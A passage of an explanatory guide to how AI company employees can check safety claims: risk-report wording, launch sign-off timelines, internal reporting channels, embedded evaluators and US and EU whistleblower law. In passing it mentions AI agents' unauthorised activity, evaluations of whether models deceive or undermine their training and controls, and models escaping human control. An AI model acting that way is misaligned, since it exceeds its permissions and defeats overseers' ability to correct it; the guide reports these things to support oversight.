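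Anthropic's reason is believable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help a competitor do the same. But that is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, and employees have already signed confidentiality agreements, so an employee could ask to see at least the redacted evidence about their own team.

#### Was the August report misleading?

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

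The gap between Anthropic's wording and METR's estimate could have innocent explanations. METR's estimate describes October, and research may have sped up after July. Anthropic and METR may also have measured different things. If a company's rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times the old one. The company could then truthfully write that AI had not yet doubled its speed.

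These explanations don't fully account for the public wording. Anthropic acknowledged in the private version that the true figure might be above two, but left that doubt out of the public sentence. The sentence accurately reported the central estimate, but it gave readers too much confidence about the one comparison that mattered for the threshold. This looks like a true but misleading statement, though a fairly mild one, because the company was hardly hiding the acceleration. Brinsa notes that Amodei named it as his first concern when he called for a slowdown in September.

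Showing a breach would require more evidence, such as an internal document, dated before the August report, in which Anthropic's staff concluded that the company had met the threshold. Evidence that the company had met the threshold and skipped whatever its policy then required would also suffice.

Anthropic's stated position changed quickly in November. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. From the public version, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current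 models.

The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so an employee should ask when Anthropic first expected its progress to double. The August report may have been a reasonable judgment at the time if that was in October, but it is much harder to defend if it was in July.

#### What employees can compare

Few employees could repeat METR's whole assessment, but many can check a small part of a safety report. An evaluator can check whether the published score, number of attempts and stated limitations for their own test match their records. Someone who is allowed to read an internal version can compare it with the public one and look for qualifications that have disappeared, such as a change from "plausibly above two" to "not yet two".

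How much a reviewer can find depends on what they have to compare the report with. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal August report. A reader with only the report can find a weak argument, but will probably miss an understated number unless the report contradicts itself. In its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR used some non-public material and judged that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response to the problems.

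Sometimes a company finds the discrepancy itself. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers and publicly corrected a past risk rating because of it. An employee should ask when the company first knew about such a gap, because it would be more serious if engineers had reported it months before and managers had published the old rating anyway.

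### Did the sign-offs come before the launch?

A safety framework usually sets an order of events. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group should make its recommendation before executives decide whether to launch. When OpenAI announced its current framework, it also promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release. An employee who knows some of the dates can check whether the events happened in that order.

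Here is an invented timetable for a model launch:

| Date | Event | What it tells an employee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Managers set a launch date of 22 June | There will be pressure to finish on time, but no rule is broken |
| 8 June | Evaluators begin testing | They have two weeks; ask whether they think that is enough |
| 15 June | Engineers retrain the model to fix a fault | Someone must repeat the tests or record why the old results still apply |
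| 19 June | Executives approve the launch | Every report that the framework requires should exist by now |
| 20 June | Evaluators finish the safeguards report | A breach, if the framework requires a review of this report before approval |
| 22 June | The company launches the model and publishes a system card | The card should describe the version that customers receive |

The retraining on 15 June is the most likely source of an honest discrepancy. Companies often adjust a model late, and repeating every test after a trivial change would waste time. Someone qualified to judge should have written a note that week explaining why the change didn't matter. An explanation that appears only after an employee asks is much less convincing.

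Most staff won't see the advisory group's papers, but they may know several of these dates from their own work. Engineers know when they last changed the model, and evaluators know when they finished testing it. They can ask a manager whether the advisory group made its recommendation before the approval, and which version of the model it considered. Both answers are short and reveal no technical secrets. If someone claims an exemption, the employee can ask the person who supposedly granted it. Murati did this when she asked OpenAI's top lawyer about Altman's account of a deployment review.

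For models at the Critical threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, so the timetable starts long before launch. According to *Path to Astra*, the company said that Astra might reach this level, and then confirmed in September 2026 that it had. An employee could ask which safeguards were running between those two announcements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates the safeguards the company uses during research, during internal deployment and after release. They include sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and close monitoring of models that staff use internally. Staff can compare the date each stage began with the date its safeguards began to work.

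#### A party before the results

In 2024 an anonymous OpenAI employee told The Washington Post that colleagues had planned a launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. "We basically failed at the process," the employee said, as quoted in *Openai safety concerns agi*. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

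Both statements could be true. A company can book a party and still cancel the launch if a test goes badly, so the party by itself proves little. It matters more what would have happened after a bad result. OpenAI followed its process, though under unpleasant time pressure, if evaluators finished every required test and executives read the results before approving the launch, but not if executives approved it first.

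#### Robinson's account

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led transparency work on the safety team. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He probably had a better view than most people of how the company's published reports relate to its release decisions. He resigned and published his criticisms in The Atlantic in October 2026.

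Robinson wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes this and other passages of the essay from TechCrunch. Robinson wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". He had never met a colleague there who had experience making aeroplanes fly safely or running nuclear reactors without a meltdown. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

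Robinson's complaint is more about the company's culture than any specific rule, so it is hard to test against a safety framework. A company can complete every required step in the right order while rushing all of them. He also called the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values "coarse". If he is right, a safety report can be accurate, on time and properly approved but still reveal little about whether the model is safe.

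OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was strengthening security in its research and testing environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. He also said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". This last claim is testable, and some evidence supports it. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model in the same week as Robinson's essay, after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

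Cancelling a launch is expensive and embarrassing, so it is good evidence that test results can change a decision. It doesn't refute Robinson, who was describing how OpenAI had worked for more than three years. OpenAI may also have been unusually careful that autumn because the public was watching and its agents' unauthorised activity was in the news.

Employees can look for a pattern across past launches by comparing their planned and actual dates. If a company's last dozen models all came out on the day managers first chose, its safety teams may have been very well prepared, or managers may not have let test results affect the date. To help tell which, employees can ask the evaluators whether they ever reported a serious problem in the final week and, if so, what happened to the launch.

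## Channels inside the company that give staff information

Employees can answer most of the questions above only if somebody inside the company replies to them or shares a document. AI companies offer staff many channels for this, from all-hands meetings to anonymous hotlines. A channel gives staff evidence about a claim, rather than just assurance, only when they would probably hear something different if the claim were false.

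Many of these channels mainly carry information from staff to management. A hotline can work exactly as intended and teach the caller nothing.

| Channel | What staff usually get | When it gives evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All-hands meeting or question session | Management's account | An executive answers a precise question or admits something unwelcome |
| Discussion channel | Colleagues' opinions and scattered facts | Someone posts what they know first-hand |
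| Internal risk report | Test results and the company's reasoning | Usually, except where the company has redacted it |
| Report of a suspected breach | An acknowledgement, perhaps an outcome | The investigator explains which records they checked |
| Anonymous hotline | Very little | The company tells staff how many reports it received and what it did |
| Board safety committee | Answers at occasional sessions | Directors have read the documents themselves |
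| Embedded evaluator | Published findings | The evaluator can see the relevant records and publish bad news |

### Meetings and discussion channels

OpenAI said in 2024 that it held regular question sessions with its board and office hours with its leaders, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Such meetings reach many people quickly, but they are weak as evidence because a thousand employees can get the same assurance from a single speaker.

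Executives sometimes reveal useful information. According to Gold, Altman told staff at the all-hands meeting on 3 March 2026 that OpenAI could not weigh in on individual military uses of its models. This is better evidence than his assurances about red lines, because an executive who only wanted to calm staff would probably not have said it.

Staff are more likely to get such answers if they ask about a record. "Does the contract define domestic surveillance, and may we read the definition?" is harder to answer with vague reassurance than "Are you comfortable with the contract?", especially if someone asks for the answer in writing.

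Discussion channels let staff combine what they know. An evaluator who remembers when a test finished and an engineer who remembers when the model last changed might together discover that the model changed after the test. But most people in a channel have no first-hand knowledge of a contract, so a long argument about it may produce no new facts. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI research scientist, called the internal discussion of the company's Pentagon deal "overwhelming", but said he was proud to work somewhere that people could speak their minds.

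Employees also have to feel safe using these channels. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal from OpenAI in October had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026).

### What Anthropic shows its staff

An internal risk report can give staff much better evidence than a meeting because it contains results they can compare with their own work. Anthropic has unusually specific public rules about who receives these reports, and has changed them twice since 2025.

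Anthropic used to write Capability Reports, on whether a model had dangerous abilities, and Safeguards Reports, on whether its protections were strong enough. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company promised to share summaries of both with all "regular-clearance" staff, apparently its standard level of internal access. In February 2026, it replaced these reports with Risk Reports and promised in a new version of the policy to show the same staff the full text. Anthropic narrowed that promise in July 2026, in the version now in force (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

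| Version | All regular-clearance staff | A smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Summaries, without highly sensitive information | Minimally redacted reports |
| February 2026 | Unredacted Risk Reports | No separate arrangement |
| July 2026 | Minimally redacted Risk Reports | Unredacted Risk Reports, for at least 200 employees |

Most staff should now see more than they did in 2025, but less than Anthropic promised them between February and July 2026. When Anthropic published the change, it explained that some information is important to the risk assessment but so sensitive that fewer people should have it, especially as the company grows. This argument is reasonable, but it means that most staff may be missing facts that affect a report's conclusion.

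The 200 people who see the unredacted report could be a useful check, since Anthropic notes that they will be able to raise concerns if they think the public version leaves out too much. How well this works depends on who they are, and the policy has no rule for choosing them. Sceptical evaluators from several teams would be a much better check than the managers who approved the report. Employees outside the group could ask how Anthropic chose its members, and whether those members may say if a redaction would change the report's conclusion. They could also ask for a list of what the company removed from their own copy, since Anthropic's promise to disclose each redaction covers only the public version.

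Staff can influence a report before it is final. Anthropic asks for internal feedback on weaknesses in a draft and sends it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Once those two approve the report, they must share the feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. An evaluator who disagrees with the draft therefore has a written route to the directors. Staff could ask whether the directors receive the actual comments or a summary.

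The reports come out every three to six months, not with each new model, so an employee worried about next week's launch may have only a draft system card to rely on.

### Reporting a suspected breach

Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its scaling policy by name or anonymously. Staff can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not work under that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The company promises to investigate, record what it finds and protect the reporter from retaliation. It also promises the board quarterly updates on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. This improves on the 2025 version, in which reports normally went to the officer alone.

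Anthropic (2026) has also added a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. This may be the most useful part of the system for someone who only wants to check a claim, because they can ask whether an event broke the rules without accusing anyone.

Anthropic has weakened its promise to publish information about internal reports of possible breaches. In 2025 it undertook to do this periodically, but it now says only that it "may" give public notice when it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk. In the scaling policy, Anthropic also does not promise to tell the person who made a report, or staff in general, how an investigation ended, though it has a separate and more detailed reporting policy. AIWI analysed the first published version of that reporting policy and noted that it covered only breaches of the scaling policy and left other misconduct to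 rules that Anthropic had not made public.

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy separates AI safety concerns from misconduct. This is sensible because a rushed safety test may be dangerous without breaking any law or company rule. The policy encourages staff to try normal, good-faith dialogue first where possible. Since April 2024, OpenAI has also run an Integrity Line that employees can use anonymously at any hour.

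When current and former staff published the *Right to Warn* letter in June 2024, OpenAI pointed to this hotline and to its board's Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The letter asked for a "verifiably anonymous" process for reaching boards and regulators. A hotline meets that request only if employees can check for themselves that nobody can trace their reports.

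Google DeepMind does not appear to have published an equivalent policy for AI safety concerns. Staff may have good internal rules, but outsiders cannot compare them with the other companies' rules or notice when Google changes them.

#### Do staff trust these channels?

There seem to be no published survey figures from 2025 or 2026 on how many AI employees know about their company's channels or trust them. AIWI says it has evidence that many employees do not know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) contains survey answers, but they come from the companies, which can accurately report having a hotline even if no employee would dare to use it.

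AIWI also warns that raising concerns internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. But that share alone doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally. If 95% of whistleblowers start by telling their employer, they would make up about 95% of the retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky. To compare the risks, we would also need to know how many people used each route without facing retaliation.

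A company could easily make its hotline more informative by giving staff the kind of figures Anthropic gives its board. For example, it could announce that it received nine safety reports last quarter, substantiated two and postponed a launch because of one. At a company with thousands of employees, these figures would seldom identify anyone, and staff would learn that reports can change decisions.

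### Asking the board

Unlike most other people an employee might ask, a director can demand documents. When Toner asked for the paperwork behind Altman's statement about GPT-4, she learned something that briefings would not have told her. An employee who reaches a director should therefore name the document that would settle the matter and ask the director to read it.

Some staff can reach directors informally. Korbak and colleagues wrote that one of them had talked with OpenAI's board members and top executives about his work on keeping models' reasoning monitorable. Most employees probably lack such contacts, so they depend on formal sessions or on someone forwarding their concerns.

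### How the channels worked for one Google employee

Before he left Google DeepMind, Alexander Turner tried nearly every internal channel he could find to stop its Pentagon deal. The following account is his. He avoided quoting private conversations without permission, and he warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of them.

In February 2026 Turner wrote to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, about the company's contracts with US immigration authorities. Dean suggested emailing Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, along with Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud. Turner emailed all three and got no reply.

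Later that month, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to accept "all lawful use" terms, Turner argued in a Google DeepMind discussion channel that the company should stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He contacted some of them privately about a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines. The petition gathered about 250 signatures within a day or two.

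Senior managers told Turner not to worry, saying that Google's leaders cared about these issues too and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. Turner wrote a memo predicting that they would sign one. He pointed to Google's record of complying with the government when less was at stake, its large government business and the prohibitions it had removed from its AI principles.

On 1 April Turner sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review body. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They did not answer his first message. After a reminder, one of them sent him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said a response would take months. He went back to the senior staff and explained that the Pentagon's deadline for its AI contracts fell in early July. One of them had asked for updates, but neither answered this message, and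 he never received an evaluation.

In late April, Turner joined more than 600 employees in signing a letter that asked Pichai to refuse classified work. Google signed the deal anyway. Turner learned of it from a group on the private messaging app Signal, and says that Google never announced it internally.

Google has publicly called the arrangement a responsible way to support national security. Hassabis has also defended working with governments in general, arguing that the world has become more dangerous and that nobody can take the success of democratic values for granted. He says Google goes ahead only when the benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

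Some of the silence Turner met has ordinary explanations. Less than four weeks passed between his message to Hassabis and the reports of a signed deal, which is not long for a large company to assess 25 unsolicited pages. Lawyers may also have told the policy staff not to discuss a live negotiation. Turner acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about.

The managers' assurances that Google would refuse are more troubling, though they may have been sincere. Either the managers did not know how the negotiations were going, or they knew and could not say. In both cases, the public record was a better guide for Turner than their assurances. An employee who hears "leadership would never sign that" should ask whether the speaker has seen the draft.

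Google also had little reason to stay silent once the press had reported the deal. It could have sent staff a short message confirming that the deal existed and naming who would answer questions, without revealing anything classified. Hundreds of employees expressed their views to Google's leaders through the petition and the letter, but none of the channels Turner used gave him information about what Google was about to sign.

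### A review body that reports to staff

Turner's proposal was partly an attempt to fix this. He has since published a version for any company that sells AI to governments, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. Its two standards are that a person must exercise appropriate control over each use of force that involves the company's AI, and that nobody may use the AI to profile people in bulk data unless they are already specific subjects of an investigation.

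A seven-member review body would check contracts against these standards. The chief scientist would appoint at least four members from AI research, two from teams that work on government sales or deployments, and one with outside expertise such as the law of war. Two or three members would hold top-secret clearances and write unclassified summaries of anything the others could not read.

The body would work roughly as follows:

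1. It receives the full terms of any contract that might involve targeting or profiling, and has ten working days to review it, or twenty if it asks for more time.
2. If it finds that the contract breaks a standard, it tells the chief scientist within two working days.
3. The chief scientist or the chief executive can require changes or go ahead anyway, but has to explain in writing why the company is going ahead.
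4. If a majority of the body still disagrees, the disagreement goes on record. Six of the seven members can send it to the board, or five if it concerns the use of force.
5. Each year the body tells all AI staff how many contracts it reviewed, how many broke a standard and how often leaders overruled it.

The body's only real veto would be over changes to the monitoring and shutdown systems that the company uses to detect violations. It could not block a contract, and would otherwise rely on leaders' reluctance to let staff see how often leaders had overruled it. Leaders could abolish the body, but only after giving AI staff 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings.

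Employees working on a deployment could ask whether it met the standards and get an answer within ten working days, without waiting for the annual report. If leaders had overruled the body, they would learn which standard was involved and whether the chief scientist or the chief executive had made the decision. The company could not then require them to keep working on that deployment.

Under these rules, Google could still have signed with the Pentagon, but the review body would have read the terms first. Staff assigned to the deployment could have learned within two weeks whether the body considered the contract acceptable, and its judgment would have been much better evidence than a manager's prediction.

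The plan has weaknesses too. Staff would see the number of overrides but not the reasons, because Turner wanted legal privilege to cover the body's discussions. The privilege might be less secure than he hopes, since US courts generally look at whether people were mainly seeking legal advice, and a lawyer's presence does not settle that. Members who want to avoid a fight might ask for small changes to a bad contract when they should find that it breaks a standard. The chief scientist could also appoint seven agreeable people, and Turner accepts that the plan relies on the chief scientist being reasonable for long enough to choose the members.

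#### Hassabis's case for trust

Hassabis doubts that such structures work. When DeepMind negotiated with Google over its independence, he wanted safety arrangements that did not depend on trust but found them very hard to get. In *The Infinity Machine*, a book about him and DeepMind, he says that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing" in a crisis. He also thinks that firm rules written years in advance will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He decided instead to build trust with Google's leaders so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety question came up.

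OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in 2023, but had to take him back within days. An advisory body would have even less power than that board.

Turner replies that an executive involved in the decisions faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and worse incentives, including company shares and friendships with colleagues. He also notes that Hassabis came to prefer trust only after Google had refused DeepMind a more independent structure. Turner thinks the weak terms of the Pentagon deal show how little Hassabis's involvement achieved. This is hard to judge because nobody outside the negotiations knows what Google would have signed without him.

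Turner's committee could help staff just by accurately reporting when the chief executive overrides it. Hassabis may be right that no committee can reliably stop a determined chief executive, but reporting an override is much easier than preventing one. Trust between senior executives might produce better decisions, but it gives a research scientist three levels down no way to check them. Google could have both trust and reporting, since Hassabis could still argue his case in private if the committee reported a yearly count of overrides.

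### Outside evaluators as readers for the staff

Embedded evaluators can examine records that most employees cannot open and publish their conclusions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving them the same access as employees. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, says that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every deployment, and nobody can assess those by testing the model alone.

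According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was the first to pledge employee-level access, and Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

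OpenAI's pilot, announced a month later, is more limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI with "scoped rules of access". They will investigate whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. The other two participants are METR and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

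Altman had promised "employee level" access, and Korbak and colleagues describe the commitment as one to "ongoing" access. OpenAI's six-week pilot is not ongoing, and its scoped access is less than most people would understand by "employee level". Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. He thinks it plausibly does. As of early December 2026, OpenAI has started a useful pilot but has not yet done what Altman promised.

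"Employee-level" access is a vague standard, because most employees cannot see customer contracts, usage logs or board papers. An evaluator with a typical research scientist's access could not check many of the claims that worry research scientists. Staff should ask which employees the company means. The announced work also concentrates on models, safeguards and the pace of research. Nobody has announced that an embedded evaluator will read OpenAI's Pentagon contract or check how military officers use the models.

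#### Who decides what evaluators can publish

The company usually controls which details an evaluator can publish, but not the evaluator's conclusion. In METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research, for example, Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence but left METR's overall judgment in place.

Anthropic's scaling policy gives the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports a similar right. They see everything except what the law or the company's legal rights require it to withhold, and they comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any of them matter to a disagreement with the company. A reviewer can therefore warn readers that something important is missing without revealing it. Anthropic must arrange such a review when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The company said in November that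 it had met that threshold, so its next heavily redacted report will probably require such a review.

Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. This is valuable because the meaning of "Apollo found no problems" depends on what Apollo could examine. OpenAI has also set out protocols for resolving disputes with evaluators, for evaluators' discussions with employees, and for the timing of publication. Employees who are allowed to talk to the evaluators could suggest which records to ask for, since they often know where a problem would show up.

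### Questions to ask about any channel

An employee can find out a lot about a channel before relying on it by asking a few questions, ideally of someone who has used it:

- When did it last change a decision? Bloomberg reported that Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone-swarm technology in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources. That suggests the review had real influence, at least on that project.
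- Has the person who answers read the relevant document, or only heard about it?
- Who decides what to leave out, and does anyone independent check those omissions?
- Is there a deadline for a reply, and what happens if nobody meets it?
- If leaders overrule a finding, will staff learn that they did?
- What happened to the last few people who used it to bring bad news?

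## What staff may lawfully ask, share and report

Employees who try to check a safety claim take some legal risk, which depends mostly on whom they talk to. Most US employees work "at will", meaning their employer can fire them for any reason the law does not forbid. The constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect them from a private employer, because it restrains only the government. Their protection comes from several statutes, each of which covers only certain people, subjects and recipients.

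The table lists acts from least to most risky. It covers US law but not classified information, which has its own rules.

| Act | What may protect the employee | What leaves them exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question inside the company | Whistleblower law, if the question amounts to reporting a suspected violation | General curiosity; opening files without permission |
| Discussing concerns with colleagues | Labour law, when non-managers act together over their working conditions | Worries only about the public; passing on restricted project details |
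| Consulting their own lawyer | Legal privilege, and immunity under trade secret law | Taking documents they had no right to open |
| Reporting to a regulator | State and federal whistleblower laws | Conduct that is harmful but outside those laws |
| Working with outside researchers | The employer's permission | Almost everything else |
| Speaking to the press | Labour law, for complaints about working conditions | Any confidential information |

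A question is safer to ask when it identifies a suspected violation. Unlike "Why isn't the March test in the system card?", the statement "I think leaving out the March test makes the card misleading, which state law forbids" is a report, and an employee who sends it to a manager in writing can later prove having made it. The employee may still be fired, but would then have a case to bring. A former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI is bringing such a case in California. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes his claim, which he has yet to prove, that the company fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its Grok chatbot.

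Federal labour law protects employees who discuss a problem among themselves only if the problem concerns their own jobs. It does not protect managers. Researchers who jointly object to a rule against talking to evaluators are probably protected, since the rule governs their work, but a group that objects to a customer's surveillance programme may not be.

An employee who wants confidential advice needs their own lawyer. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not excuse unauthorised access to files. An employee can usually describe what they saw in the course of their work and let the lawyer advise on whether to hand over any documents.

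### California's law for AI employees

SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main US law written with AI employees in mind. It applies to companies that train the largest models. Its strongest protections are for "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator who tests models for bioweapons knowledge is clearly covered, but a sales engineer who happens to discover such knowledge in a model probably isn't. Contractors aren't covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

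Covered employees can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". This is a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping human control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so if the Pentagon lawfully used OpenAI's models to watch millions of Americans, employees could not report that as a catastrophic risk.

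Covered employees can also report a breach of SB 53 itself, which is probably more useful to someone checking a safety claim. The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a breach occurred, but doesn't have to prove it.

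The employee can take either kind of report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel and send each person who uses it a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken in response. This goes further than Anthropic's scaling policy, although an update saying only that the investigation is continuing would probably count.

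If a covered employee sues over a dismissal, they must show that their report contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway. This rule favours employees, though a court may take years to apply it.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects staff outside the definition, as it does any employee, if they report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone in the company who can correct it. It could therefore protect the sales engineer for reporting a misleading system card as a suspected violation of SB 53. The engineer would not be protected for reporting a danger that broke no law, and would have no right to monthly updates.

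### New York, Illinois and Congress

New AI safety laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. For now, staff there rely on general whistleblower laws, which are in some ways broader than SB 53. New York's law covers former employees and many independent contractors. It protects reports of anything workers reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Workers must usually make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before reporting to a public body. Illinois also protects workers who report illegal or dangerous conduct in good faith to the government or a supervisor.

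The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend similar protection nationwide. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* explains that the bill would make restrictive non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against people who report AI dangers, let them go to federal court despite an arbitration clause, and entitle those who win to double back pay. AIWI describes the bill as still moving through Congress, so nobody can rely on it yet. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

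### European rules

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has explicitly applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, provided they reasonably believed their information was true. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. Staff can also report directly to the authorities.

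Unlike the American laws, the directive sometimes protects people who go public. It protects them if they told the authorities and got no appropriate response in time, if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or have little chance of success.

These rules would help an employee in a Paris office much more than one in San Francisco, even if both worked on the same model. They don't cover Google DeepMind's staff in London, who depend on Britain's whistleblower law. The AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so it is little help with questions about a Pentagon contract.

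### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026. Before then, the law already forbade the company to defraud its private investors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, barred it from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible violations. The main addition for staff is protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. Google's staff already had this protection because Google's parent company is listed.

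Suppose a listed AI company tells investors that it always completes its safety tests before a launch, and an evaluator knows of a launch where it didn't. She can report this to her manager as a possibly false statement to investors, without having to show that anyone might die. If the company retaliates, she has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. The Dodd-Frank Act also provides double back pay, but only to people who reported to the SEC in writing before the retaliation. Under the same act, informants whose information leads to more than $1 million in penalties receive 10% to 30% of the money.

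Securities law covers only "material" statements, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A statement about an unfinished test may well qualify if the test could have delayed the company's main product, but one about a test of a minor feature probably wouldn't. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission, or saying nothing about a subject, does not break the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, although a half-truth can. A company could therefore break that rule by reporting only the bioweapons tests its model passed, even if it would have been safe had it never mentioned them.

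Once a lab is listed on a stock exchange, an unpublished test result could move its share price, so an employee who trades on the result, or passes it to someone who does, may be guilty of insider trading.

### Classified information

None of these laws lets an employee give classified information to a journalist, an outside researcher or a lawyer without clearance. Doing so can be a crime, even if the information reveals wrongdoing. Employees also need the federal government's approval to give classified information to a state attorney general.

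Lawful reports of classified information go to officials with the right clearance, such as the Pentagon's inspector general or, under set procedures, the congressional intelligence committees. An employee can ask the inspector general's office how to file such a report, leaving classified details out of the question.

A separate federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report illegal conduct, gross mismanagement or serious danger connected with a Pentagon contract. They can report to an inspector general, a member of Congress or a company official responsible for investigating. It is unclear how far this law covers "other transactions", a flexible type of agreement that probably includes OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Anyone who might need the law's protection should therefore ask a lawyer with a security clearance before reporting.

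### An example: the missing test result

Suppose an evaluator at a large Californian lab tests whether a new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and the model does so in 6 of 50 attempts. The published system card mentions only a test of an earlier version, which didn't give such help in any attempt.

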